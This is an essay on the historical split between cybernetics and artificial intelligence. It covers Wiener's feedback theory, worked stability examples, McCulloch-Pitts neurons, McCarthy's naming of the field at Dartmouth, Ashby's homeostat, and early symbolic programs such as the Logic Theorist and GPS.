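# The split between cybernetics and artificial intelligence, and what it explains about AI safety research

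## Cybernetics and feedback before 1955

Cybernetics is the study of feedback, control and communication in machines, animals and societies. In *Cybernetics*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) took the name from the Greek word for steersman. The field grew out of physiology and wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. By 1950, engineers, neurophysiologists, psychologists and anthropologists were meeting under its name, and they regularly discussed how a machine might think.

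The term "artificial intelligence" is newer than "cybernetics"; the mathematician John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed it in 1955. The people who adopted it soon separated from cybernetics in name, methods, funding and institutions ("the split"). AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, especially very capable ones, and AI alignment is the part concerned with making systems pursue what people intend. Both involve keeping a powerful system on a desired course, and engineers have a large literature on that problem, much of it about feedback. Do today's AI safety researchers know that literature? If they know it poorly, how much of that gap is due to the split?

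### Purpose as the correction of error

A system with feedback measures the result of an action and uses the measurement to choose the next action. A thermostat measures the room temperature and turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. The thermostat is a regulator, the part of a system that chooses actions to keep some quantity within bounds despite disturbances such as an open window.

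Researchers extended the idea of feedback from thermostats to minds through work on air defence. During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Anti-aircraft fire turned out not to justify a special device, but the project led to a theory of purpose, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. Wiener and Bigelow developed the theory with Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard Medical School.

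In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by what an outside observer can see, leaving aside the internal workings of the thing observed. They held that a roulette wheel has no purpose, and neither does a clock, which runs in good order but does not move toward a final state. A torpedo that homes on its target does have a purpose. Signals from the target steer it by its error, the difference between its current position and where it needs to be. They called this kind of behaviour "teleological", from the old philosophical term for explanation by ends. Teleology had a bad name because it seemed to need a cause that comes later than its effect. The 1943 definition avoids this problem because each correction is driven by the error at that moment.

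This falls well short of showing that a torpedo has purposes in the sense that a person does. The paper counts an act as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, a definition that Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted was vague. The narrower term is easier to apply, because an engineer can check whether an error signal exists and whether it changes what the machine does. But it excludes some purposeful behaviour. A snake that strikes at a frog gets no further information about the frog once the strike has begun, so the paper classes the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback.

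This feedback is negative, meaning that the signal opposes any departure from the goal. Positive feedback adds to the input instead of correcting it. The 1943 paper describes how a loop designed to be negative can still go wrong. A machine following a moving light can overshoot, correct too strongly in the other direction, and swing more widely each time until it misses the light altogether. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, makes similar swings when bringing a glass of water to the mouth.

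In his 1948 account, Wiener recalled that the theory came first. He and Bigelow then asked Rosenblueth whether any illness makes a patient overshoot and swing out of control, and Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, a known result of cerebellar injury. Wiener considered this a very significant confirmation of the theory. But the account relies on the memory of someone with a stake in the theory, and one disease that fits is weak evidence about how brains work.

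Wiener and Rosenblueth's 1946 work on cats is better evidence. They loaded a cat's thigh muscle until a tap set it contracting rhythmically, then calculated the rate with the methods engineers used for self-steering machinery that had started to oscillate. The calculation gave about 13.9 contractions a second, and the observed rates ran from 7 to 30, mostly between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent, which overstates it, but he held the work back for further experiments.

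### One loop, with numbers

Three more terms make it possible to say exactly when a correction backfires. Gain is the size of the correction for each unit of error. Delay is the time between an error and the action that responds to it. A loop is stable if errors die away after a disturbance, and unstable if they grow.

Write x(t) for the error at step t, and let the regulator subtract k times the error at every step, so that k is the gain:

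x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t)

Each step multiplies the error by (1 − k), so the error shrinks when 1 − k lies between −1 and 1, or equivalently when k lies between 0 and 2. At k = 1, a single step removes the error. At k = 1.5, the regulator overcorrects, but each overshoot is half the size of the previous error, so the loop settles.

Now let the regulator act on a measurement that is one step old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

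In this example, both loops use k = 1.5 and start from an error of 10. The delayed loop also needs the error from the previous step, assumed to be 10 as well.

| Step | Error, fresh measurement | Error, measurement one step old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −20 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −12.5 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 17.5 |
| 5 | −0.31 | 36.25 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 7 | −0.08 | −44.38 |
| 8 | 0.04 | −59.38 |

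The two loops agree at step 1. By then the error is −5, already past the target, and the right move is upward. The delayed regulator still has the old reading of 10, so it pushes down by another 15 and lands at −20. From there it is always answering a situation that has gone. (At step 6 the error is back at 10, and someone who looked only then might think that nothing much had happened.)

Substituting an error of the form x(t) = rᵗ into the delayed loop gives r² − r + k = 0, whose roots show where the loop becomes unstable. For k up to 1/4, both roots are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error dies away without swinging. Above 1/4, the roots are a complex pair of size √k, so the error swings from side to side and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √k at each step. The swings shrink if k is below 1, repeat the same six-step cycle indefinitely if k is exactly 1, and grow by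 about 22 per cent a step if k is 1.5.

So the delay has lowered the upper limit on safe gains from 2 to 1, although the correction rule is the same. Someone who tested k = 1.5 on undelayed measurements would have judged it safe. With k = 0.5, the delayed loop does settle, with errors of 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25, 0 that continue to shrink.

Lowering the gain does not stabilise every loop. Wiener used an example from a textbook by L. A. MacColl, in which a gyrocompass steers a ship. If the compass error sets the speed at which the rudder turns, a single feedback from the compass cannot stabilise the ship, however low the gain, but two feedbacks can. Wiener also analysed a loop in which the machine only delays its input, and found that it is stable only when the feedback strength is below 1. The loop in the table is a different one that happens to have the same limit.

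### Control theory is older

Control theory is the engineering mathematics of using feedback to make a system behave as wanted. Both the theory and the devices it describes are older than cybernetics. *The Things We Do* describes a water clock from antiquity in which Ktesibios kept the water in a vessel at a constant level, much as the float in a toilet cistern does. James Watt fitted steam engines with a governor, a pair of spinning balls that rise as the engine speeds up, closing the steam valve. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell published an analysis of governors in 1868, which Wiener called the first significant paper on feedback mechanisms. Wiener chose the name cybernetics partly to honour that paper, since "governor" comes from the same Greek word by way of Latin.

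Wiener credited the term "feedback" to control engineers and referred readers who wanted a precise treatment to MacColl. He also made his own contribution to engineering, a method for designing predictors and filters from the statistics of the signals they would handle. In earlier designs, the better a predictor followed a smooth path, the more easily a small irregularity made it oscillate. Wiener's method found the design with the smallest average squared error for a given kind of signal.

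Cybernetics mostly extended control theory to new subjects. Control engineers studied how to keep a ship or a boiler steady, and cyberneticists claimed that the same account would cover a hand reaching for a pencil, and perhaps a society. Wiener had doubts about applying it to societies. When the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to turn to social problems, he declined because good statistics require long runs of data under constant conditions, and societies change too quickly to provide them.

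Control theory still has its own journals and departments, while cybernetics has shrunk to a small field. In the preface to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics*, Wiener was already worried that the book might look trite to designers of automatic controls. Whether AI safety researchers know cybernetics is therefore a separate question from whether they know control theory. A researcher who has never read Wiener may understand gain and delay from an engineering course, and one who has read him closely may still be unable to say when the loop in the table becomes unstable.

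### Neurons that compute logic

In the other founding paper of 1943, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the young mathematician Walter Pitts studied what a network of nerve cells could compute in principle. The paper has hardly anything to do with error correction. McCulloch and Pitts (1943) simplified the cells drastically, assuming that a neuron either fires or does not. In their model, a neuron fires when a fixed number of its excitatory inputs arrive together, but any single inhibitory input stops it. The only significant delay occurs at the junctions between cells, and the wiring never changes.

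Cells like these can perform logical operations. A neuron with two exciting inputs, A and B, and a threshold of two fires only if both A and B have fired. With a threshold of one, it fires if A or B has fired. If the threshold stays at one but B is an inhibiting input, the neuron fires only if A has fired and B has not.

McCulloch and Pitts used a skin illusion as an example. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, a person feels heat; if it stays, the person feels only cold. They wrote this as two logical statements about time. The "cold" neuron fires if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. The "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago and then stopped. They then built the network from the two statements piece by piece, following a fixed procedure.

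Every network without loops computes a logical expression about which inputs fired when, and every such expression of a permitted form can be computed by some network. "Not A" on its own is not permitted, because a neuron stays silent when all its inputs are silent. Networks with loops require more complex logic to describe.

These networks do not learn, which is a large omission for a theory of the brain. McCulloch and Pitts argued that any network whose thresholds and connections change with experience can be replaced by an imaginary fixed network that behaves the same way. But they denied that this explained learning, which they took to be a real and lasting change in the nerves. Historians and scientists still often call the paper a landmark in the history of cybernetics, as Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits*.

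### What the book and the conferences joined

By the end of 1943 there were two lines of work. One dealt with continuous feedback, where quantities vary smoothly and the mathematics is that of vibrations and differential equations. Its main question was whether the loop would settle. The other used logic to study networks of on-off neurons, where everything is true or false, and the main question was what a network could compute. A network without loops cannot be unstable in the sense of the table above, since each signal passes through only once. The difference matters because after 1955 engineers carried on with feedback as control theory, whereas work on on-off neurons depended on the support of people who wanted to build thinking machines.

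Research on feedback and research on neural circuits came together when Pitts moved to MIT in the autumn of 1943 to work with Wiener. Wiener showed him modern vacuum tubes and explained that they could implement his neural circuits in hardware. Wiener thought the fast computing machines then being built were an almost ideal model of the nervous system, with a neuron's firing corresponding to a binary digit. His 1948 book therefore follows a chapter on feedback and oscillation with one on computing machines and the nervous system.

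Wiener argued that control and communication are one problem, because a regulator acts on messages about the world and it makes little difference whether wires or nerves carry them. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early survey of the field, makes the point in terms of closed paths, stating that information travels around the circuit and the energy does not matter.

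The Macy conferences tested how much the two lines had in common. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a sponsor of medical research, paid for ten meetings between March 1946 and April 1953, which McCulloch chaired. The published record is poor, with no proceedings for the first five meetings. The best short guide, the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, relies on histories that Steve Heims and Jean-Pierre Dupuy wrote long afterwards. At the opening meeting, the mathematician John von Neumann described digital computers, Wiener spoke on self-regulating mechanisms, and McCulloch spoke on neural networks that do logic. The series was first called "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems", and the word "cybernetics" entered the title only with the seventh meeting, in 1950.

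The Macy conferences had feedback in their title from the start, but it did not dominate the discussions. Dupuy sorted the discussions by subject and counted 17 on whether a logic machine is a good model of brain and computer, which he links to McCulloch. He counted 7 on analogies between organisms and machines and 4 on information theory, which he links to Wiener. Another reader might draw the categories differently, but the gap is wide enough that some changes to them would not close it.

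The two lines did not merge. At the first meeting, the physiologist Ralph Gerard objected that the brain works more by continuous quantities than by digits, and he was still making that objection in 1950, which frustrated many in the room. The geneticist Max Delbrück, who visited once, in 1948, told Heims in the 1960s that the meeting had been "vacuous in the extreme". When McCulloch wrote up what the group had agreed on after ten conferences, he said that "we have learned to know one another a bit better", according to the American Society for Cybernetics.

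In Europe, the French computer designer Louis Couffignal held a conference on calculating machines and human thought in Paris from 8 to 13 January 1951. IEEE Spectrum's *Cybernetics, Computer Design, and a Meeting of the Minds* reconstructs the event from one participant's papers. The first four days covered new computers and the problems that suited them, and the last two covered logic and the physiology of the nervous system. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, presented his homeostat, an electrical device that adapts to its surroundings, and the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter showed robot "tortoises" that responded to light. Wiener and McCulloch also spoke, and McCulloch told the audience, "Brains are calculating machines, but man-made calculating machines are not yet brains." The participant list has 259 names, including 184 from France, 40 from Britain and 5 from the United States.

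## The name artificial intelligence and the 1956 Dartmouth workshop

In the early 1950s, people who wanted to build a thinking machine had several names for the work. Ray Solomonoff, who would spend the summer of 1956 at Dartmouth, told a girlfriend in 1950 that cybernetics had been his chief interest for four or five years. Others called the work automata theory or just thinking machines. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early program for proving theorems, preferred "complex information processing". Grace Solomonoff lists these names in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, which reconstructs the summer mostly from notes that Ray Solomonoff and another participant, Trenchard More, took at the time.

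### The documents of 1955

In 1955 McCarthy was an assistant professor at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. He was also editing a book with Claude Shannon, a founder of information theory who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories. The book, published in 1956 as *Automata Studies*, was about automata, abstract machines that move from one state to another by fixed rules.

McCarthy first approached the Rockefeller Foundation about a summer meeting in February 1955. In June he and Shannon discussed it with Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research. McCarthy, Shannon, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester then signed *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which asked the foundation to help ten men work together for two months. Minsky was a young Harvard mathematician who had built a machine that simulated learning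 in nerve nets, and Rochester designed computers at IBM. The four started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described exactly enough for a machine to simulate it.

"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" lists seven topics: programming computers, the use of language, neuron nets, the size of calculations, self-improvement, forming abstractions, and the role of randomness in creativity. The section on neuron nets is about how hypothetical neurons could be arranged to form concepts, and it names Pitts and McCulloch among those who had already worked on the problem.

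The proposal contains a good deal of cybernetics, though it never uses the word or mentions Wiener. Shannon wanted to study networks in which information flows around closed loops, and he noted that delay becomes very important in them. Minsky described a machine that learns to seek goals by trial and error, which he thought was not hard to design. He wanted to give it an internal model of its surroundings so that it could try actions there before trying them in the world. The machine could then avoid some errors altogether, whereas a homing torpedo corrects an error only after it occurs.

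Rochester had been simulating neuron nets on IBM computers to test the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of the brain. He reported that too many links between neuron activity and problem solving were still unknown for the approach to work. He then planned to write a program for some limited class of problems that call for originality.

McCarthy came closest to criticising cybernetics. He wrote that a machine would not develop very complicated behaviour if it applied trial and error directly to the relation between what it senses and how it moves. He argued that because people use language to handle complicated matters, the machine should apply trial and error at that higher level, by stating conjectures and testing them. McCarthy therefore already had a technical objection to one cybernetic approach in August 1955, but he did not connect it with his choice of name, which the proposal does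 not explain.

The four asked for $13,500, though the items in their budget add up to $13,000. The foundation gave about half. Morison told McCarthy that mathematical models of thought were still hard to grasp clearly, and that this suggested "a modest gamble". Later accounts are not always careful with these details. In the Dartmouth alumni magazine in 2026, Judith Hertog put the request at $14,000 and credited McCarthy with a sentence about a nearly programmable machine that comes from Minsky's part of the proposal.

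### Four recollections

McCarthy explained the name several times. The earliest explanation considered here is in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), a short memoir he drafted that April, more than thirty years after the proposal. He warned readers that he had written it from memory, without interviewing anyone or looking at documents. He recalled that Shannon had wanted a modest title for *Automata Studies* and had ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the submitted papers "pedestrian", so when he had to name the summer study, he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". He also vaguely remembered having seen or heard the phrase "artificial intelligence" before, though nobody had found a reference.

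Cybernetics is missing from this explanation and from the first draft of *The Dartmouth Conference*, which McCarthy had written ten days earlier. He did credit wartime electronics and control systems with getting many more people to think about intelligent machines, so he had not forgotten the period.

Cybernetics came up the following year, when McCarthy reviewed a collection of essays edited by the sociologist Brian Bloomfield. His early notes for the review, from March 1988, contain nothing about cybernetics, but he had a full draft by July. In *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, McCarthy (1988) gave, as "one of the reasons" for his choice of name, a wish to keep his work from being linked with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback, which uses continuously varying quantities, was misguided. He also wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener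 as a "guru" or argue with him.

In the July draft, McCarthy also said that some of the AI pioneers "carefully avoided" the name cybernetics to keep the distinction clear. The version on his Stanford web page, *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, omits that line but keeps the passage about escaping cybernetics.

McCarthy spoke about the name again in 2006, at a meeting marking the workshop's fiftieth anniversary. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, he said he had resisted the words "computer" and "computational" in deference to Wiener, who was promoting analog devices. It seems odd that McCarthy deferred to Wiener while also wanting to escape him, but a young mathematician could well have felt both ways about a famous one.

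A year later the computer scientist Nils Nilsson interviewed him for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). Nilsson asked what he had called the field before the workshop. McCarthy replied that he had not had a phrase for it, but needed one for the summer project. "I had to call it something, so I called it 'Artificial Intelligence'", he said. He repeated that he had hoped for more papers on intelligence in *Automata Studies*, but he was milder about the book than in 1987. He said he had no right to complain, since it contained Stephen Kleene's famous paper on automata. He did not mention cybernetics when he explained the name.

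### How far to trust them

The recollections are compatible, because "one of the reasons" leaves room for others, but it is hard to know how much weight to give each reason. In his 1988 review, McCarthy praised Herbert Stoyan, a historian of the programming language Lisp, for checking what people told him against the early documents. He also told one of Bloomfield's contributors to get hold of the Dartmouth proposal if he wanted to know what its authors had in mind.

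McCarthy's own recollections contain some errors when checked against the proposal. In 1987 he recalled asking for $15,000 and believed that Oliver Selfridge of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had signed the proposal, but the request was for $13,500 and Selfridge did not sign. In 2007 he recalled going down to MIT to see Shannon about the plan, but the proposal lists Shannon's employer as Bell Laboratories. These errors are small, and people often remember a motive better than a sum of money, but no document can correct a misremembered motive in the same way.

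McCarthy made the 1988 statement while disputing one of the chapters he was reviewing, in which J. Schopman traced the pioneers of AI back to a number of earlier workers. McCarthy replied that many of them had influenced him only negatively, and his remark about cybernetics follows directly. Arguing for his independence may have reminded him of a real motive or led him to overstate it.

The guests proposed in 1955 are evidence that McCarthy was not rejecting all cyberneticists in his remark. At the June meeting with Morison, he and Shannon suggested inviting Ashby, who built the homeostat, and perhaps Donald MacKay, a British information theorist. Selfridge, who had links with Wiener's group, was also on the list. McCarthy was asking a foundation to pay for these guests, so at most he was avoiding the word "cybernetics," the emphasis on analog feedback, and Wiener himself.

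McCarthy's description also leaves out the on-off logic of McCulloch and Pitts, which was as much a part of cybernetics as analog feedback. He himself reports in *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* that Minsky denied any influence from Wiener or von Neumann but acknowledged that of McCulloch and Pitts.

The story that McCarthy chose the name to get away from cybernetics has been repeated enough to look better supported than it is. Grace Solomonoff gives the same motive, including the fear of having Wiener as a guru, and cites a 2010 history by Nilsson, but the wording is so close to McCarthy's review that it almost certainly goes back to him. His testimony is good evidence that he later saw the name as a way out of cybernetics, but weak evidence that this mattered more in 1955 than his wish for a bolder name. It also cannot show why anyone else adopted the term.

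### Programs instead of machines

The documents better support another claim in McCarthy's review. He wrote that the idea of achieving AI by programming computers rather than building special machines was first emphasized publicly at Dartmouth. In his view, Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby, MacKay and even von Neumann had not thought in those terms.

In the first topic of their 1955 proposal, McCarthy and colleagues argued that if a machine can do a job, then someone can program a computer to simulate that machine. They admitted that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but they thought the major obstacle was that people did not know how to write the programs. McCarthy himself had hardly thought about using computers for AI until a summer job at IBM in 1955 changed his thinking. The proposal dates from the end of that summer.

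McCarthy acknowledged that the British mathematician Alan Turing had already made the point in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In about 1979, he asked the members of a panel on the field's history whether they had read Turing's paper early in their AI work, and none had. He added that Newell and Simon were already writing programs before the workshop.

Choosing programs over machines did little to determine what the programs should contain. A programmer could simulate a neuron net, a feedback loop or a chess player, and Rochester was simulating neuron nets in 1955. The turn to programming broke with the habit of building devices, which Ashby, Walter and Minsky had shared, but it was compatible with most of cybernetic theory. A later researcher could have implemented cybernetic ideas in software and still called the work artificial intelligence.

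### Who came

On 26 May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven participants. Minsky, Bigelow, MacKay, Ray Solomonoff, John Holland and McCarthy were to stay for the whole period; Shannon, Rochester and Selfridge for four weeks; and Newell and Simon for the first two weeks. Bigelow was Wiener's co-author on the 1943 theory of purpose, so McCarthy was planning to spend the summer with one of the founders of cybernetics.

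The workshop did not go as planned. MacKay and Holland did not come, and Rochester sent his student More for three weeks. The workshop ran for about eight weeks, from around 18 June to 17 August, but only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. Between three and about eight people attended the daily sessions, and they had the top floor of the mathematics department to themselves.

Ray Solomonoff's list of those who attended has twenty entries, one of them an unnamed friend of another visitor. It includes Ashby, McCulloch and Bigelow but not Wiener. More's list has 32 names and includes Wiener at number 30, just after Pitts. But More ranked people by a mixture of attendance, interest, importance to the project and "suggested attendance", and the same part of his list includes MacKay and Holland, who did not attend. Most likely, someone suggested that Wiener attend, but he never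 came.

Neither list is complete. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, worked from unpublished archives, and Grace Solomonoff cites him for visits by three more people: Bernard Widrow, W. A. Clark and B. G. Farley. The notes record some of what the cyberneticists on Ray Solomonoff's list said. McCulloch discussed Turing machines and said that he believed the human brain was one. More's notes date this to 25 July, although his own attendance record doesn't list McCulloch that day. Bigelow spoke on 15 August and, like McCarthy, was wary of vague talk that people hoped to turn into machine language later.

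After the workshop, McCarthy circulated a list of 47 people interested in "the artificial intelligence problem". It again included Ashby, Bigelow, McCulloch and MacKay but not Wiener. The list defines the problem as making a machine behave in ways that would be called intelligent if a human behaved that way. This definition is often quoted as if it came from the proposal.

### Ashby's talk on 23 July

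The clearest meeting of the two fields came on Monday 23 July, when Ashby spoke to McCarthy, Minsky, More and Ray Solomonoff. He mentioned his new book, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, and argued that even a simple machine looks remarkable to an observer who cannot see part of the mechanism. He then described the homeostat.

The original homeostat had four units, each with a magnetic needle, and each unit's output fed into the others. If the wiring made the whole system stable, the needles stayed near the centre. If it did not, one or more needles swung out until they hit a stop, which set off a stepping switch that changed the connections. This repeated until the machine happened on a stable wiring.

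The homeostat had two levels of feedback. At the first level, the units acted on one another continuously through the existing wiring, as in any control loop. The second level changed the wiring, but only when a needle went out of bounds, and it ignored the direction of the error. The homeostat therefore had to find the right response, which a thermostat has built in.

A simplified version with two units shows why the machine could not judge its switches one by one. Let x and y be the distances of two needles from the centre, and let each unit respond only to the other:

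x(t+1) = b·y(t)

y(t+1) = c·x(t)

Every two steps multiply x by b·c, so the needles settle when that product lies between −1 and 1. With b = 2 and c = 0.25, the deviation halves every two steps, but if c is 1 instead, it doubles. Whether a value of b works depends on c, so a search has to test combinations.

Each unit's switch had 25 positions, so four units allowed 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 wirings, and a fifth would raise the number to almost ten million. The machine could stop at any stable wiring, so it did not have to try them all. If a share p of the wirings is stable and each try is an independent random draw, the search takes 1/p tries on average. If one wiring in a hundred is stable, the average is 100 tries, however many wirings there are.

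The trouble comes if the stable share shrinks as the machine grows. More's notes record the criticism that the time for solving a problem goes up exponentially with the number of units. Suppose, for illustration, that the share is one half for a single unit and halves again with each one added, and that each try takes a second:

| Units | Possible wirings | Average number of tries | Average time |
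|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 390,625 | 16 | 16 seconds |
| 10 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | about 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 40 | about 8.3 × 10⁵⁵ | about 1.1 × 10¹² | about 35,000 years |

A faster machine only postpones the problem. Doubling the speed pays for one more unit.

Ray Solomonoff noted, as a second fault, that the homeostat kept no memory of earlier solutions. If it adapted to situation A and then to situation B, adapting to A again took as long as it had the first time. To avoid this, a machine would have to store the switch positions that had worked for A and also recognise A when it recurred, and the homeostat could do neither.

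These are the kind of faults McCarthy had objected to in the proposal, since the homeostat applies trial and error directly to the relation between inputs and responses. But the notes do not describe a confrontation. Ashby was fascinated by the idea that a table of random numbers contains everything one could want, which leaves selection as the only problem. McCarthy thought the only real problem was search and how to speed it up. Ray Solomonoff wrote that Ashby felt the same "but has fewer ideas". Ashby wanted to begin slowly, as evolution did, and work up to more complex things.

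Ashby and McCarthy therefore agreed on the problem but differed over what could shorten the search. Ashby's homeostat could not shorten it, because it had no way to use a failed wiring to choose the next one to try.

### What Newell and Simon brought

Before the workshop, Newell and Simon had written the Logic Theorist with the programmer J. C. Shaw. The program looks for proofs in mathematical logic and uses rules of thumb to cut down the search. McCarthy said in the Computer History Museum interview that Newell and Simon were further ahead than anyone else, although they came for just a few days. In 1987 he wrote that only their team and Arthur Samuel, who was writing a program at IBM that learned to play checkers, had results from running programs, while he and Minsky "had theories".

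Newell and Simon also brought a programming technique. Their language, IPL, stored information as lists, which can grow and take on the structure of whatever they represent. McCarthy adopted the idea but disliked the language, and in 1958 he began work on his own, Lisp. Although Newell and Simon gave him more than any other participants did, they continued for some years to call their subject "complex information processing" rather than "artificial intelligence".

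Little happened at Dartmouth in the summer of 1956 that looks like a founding, though Dartmouth College describes that summer as the birth of the field. McCarthy had hoped for a joint result, and on 7 August he sounded people out about chess. Ray Solomonoff noted that Minsky was very much against it, Shannon doubted its relevance, and Rochester would go along if nobody had anything better. Nothing came of it. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy recalled that there was no real joint work and that those already working on AI mostly carried on as before. Solomonoff judged at the time that the project "wasn't very suggestive", though he had learned how poor most thought in the field was. Trenchard More had a better impression and named many people who had influenced him.

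The disagreements in the notes also don't follow a division between AI and cybernetics. Ray Solomonoff wanted machines that used probability to learn to predict from examples, while most of the others were working on deduction. Selfridge thought deductive logic rather useless for some machines and held that learning needs some statistics, which McCarthy denied. Solomonoff also wanted to work lightly on many easy problems to find what they had in common, while most participants preferred to go deeply into one. Ashby and McCarthy were on the same side here, since both were working on limited, well-defined problems.

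Minsky later said that his thinking changed that summer. In a tribute to Ray Solomonoff, he wrote that he had developed many theories about how neural networks might learn, and that Solomonoff's scheme for symbolic prediction "completely replaced" them. This is also a late recollection, and a tribute may exaggerate a friend's influence. But notes from August 1956 show Minsky presenting a machine that would prove theorems in geometry by drawing diagrams, so he was working on symbolic problems by then.

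Researchers were still studying neuron nets, though. The *Directory of Box A*, an index of the papers that Ray Solomonoff kept from the workshop, lists the Logic Theorist and a study of Hebb's cell assemblies (groups of neurons that come to fire together) by Rochester's group. Both appeared in September 1956 in the proceedings of a symposium on information theory. The volume gave no sign that proof by symbols and learning by simulated neurons belonged to different fields. *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, dates the firm boundaries to the 1960s, when the leaders of AI began to exclude some topics they had inherited from cybernetics and automata studies.

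## The turn to symbolic programs, 1956 to 1969

Between 1956 and 1969, most people who called their subject artificial intelligence came to favour symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from programs that manipulate discrete symbols by rules and search. The main alternative was the neural network, a system of simple units whose behaviour depends on the adjustable strengths of the connections between them. For much of this period, the same people followed both approaches.

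### The Logic Theorist

Newell and Simon conceived the Logic Theorist in December 1955, according to the memoir *Allen Newell* (National Academies Press). The program worked in propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if". Its task was to prove theorems that Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had derived from a few axioms in *Principia Mathematica*.

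The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. A program that started from the axioms and applied the rules until that theorem turned up would prove a vast number of unwanted theorems on the way. Minsky outlined the backward procedure in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). The program searches the axioms and the theorems it already has for one that would yield the target in a single step. If the target is Q and the program finds "if P then Q", a proof of P would complete the proof of Q, so P becomes a subproblem. If a quick attempt at P fails, the program adds P to the end of a list of problems, which it works through in the same way. It stops when it has a complete proof or nothing left to try.

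The program's rules of thumb, called heuristics, did not guarantee an answer. One dropped subproblems that were probably false. *The Logic Theory Machine*, the 1956 report on the program, likens such methods to the way people solve problems and contrasts them with the systematic procedures that computers normally followed.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, and one of its proofs was better than the original, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. This was less impressive than it sounds, because the logician Hao Wang soon showed that a systematic method could prove the same theorems with far less computing and would never miss one. Minsky replied that Wang's method made no use of earlier results and would degrade on harder problems, and that Newell and Simon cared about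 difficult problems in general, not these theorems. His defence of the research is fair, but in making it he conceded that the program was a poor way to prove theorems in propositional logic. He also reported that the heuristics did little for the program's overall efficiency.

### The General Problem Solver

*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described a successor, usually called GPS. GPS starts with a state, which describes how things stand, and a goal, which describes how they should be. It compares the two, picks out a difference, and consults a table of the operators that tend to reduce each kind of difference. An operator is a permitted move that turns one state into another. GPS applies one of the listed operators, compares the new state with the goal, and repeats.

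Minsky reviewed a small example. The starting state is S ∧ (¬P ⊃ Q), which reads "S, and if not P then Q". The goal is (Q ∨ P) ∧ S, which reads "Q or P, and S".

| State | Difference from the goal | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| S ∧ (¬P ⊃ Q) | S is on the wrong side of ∧ | A ∧ B becomes B ∧ A |
| (¬P ⊃ Q) ∧ S | ⊃ stands where the goal has ∨ | ¬A ⊃ B becomes A ∨ B |
| (P ∨ Q) ∧ S | P and Q are in the wrong order | A ∨ B becomes B ∨ A |
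| (Q ∨ P) ∧ S | None | |

This problem is easy because each operator applies as soon as GPS picks it. When an operator does not apply yet, GPS sets a subgoal of meeting the operator's conditions.

Suppose a robot is in room B, a box is in room A, and the goal is to have both in room B. The difference is the position of the box, and the operator that reduces it is pushing. But the robot must be in the same room as the box to push it, so GPS sets up the subgoal of getting the robot into room A, for which the operator is walking. The solution is to walk to A and push the box to B. The walk increases the number of things in the wrong room from one to two, before the push reduces it to zero. A machine that made only moves that reduced this number would therefore never move the robot out of room B.

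Subgoals can also greatly reduce a search. Minsky considered a problem with ten choices at each step and a solution twenty steps long, which gives 10²⁰ sequences to try. Four evenly spaced intermediate goals would cut this into five searches of four steps each, or 50,000 sequences in total. Even if a million sets of intermediate goals failed before one worked, the direct search would still be about two billion times larger. Ashby's homeostat could not reduce its search this way. GPS can do so only if its table matches differences to operators that reduce them, and for a hard problem someone first has to discover those differences and operators.

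### How much of this was feedback

Minsky wrote that the goal a problem defines is just "to reduce the 'difference' between the present state and the desired state". Rosenblueth and colleagues had described a homing torpedo in similar terms in 1943. GPS measures an error, acts to reduce it, and measures again. Minsky also defended the cyberneticists' word "teleological", because he found it hard to see how anyone could solve problems without thinking about purposes.

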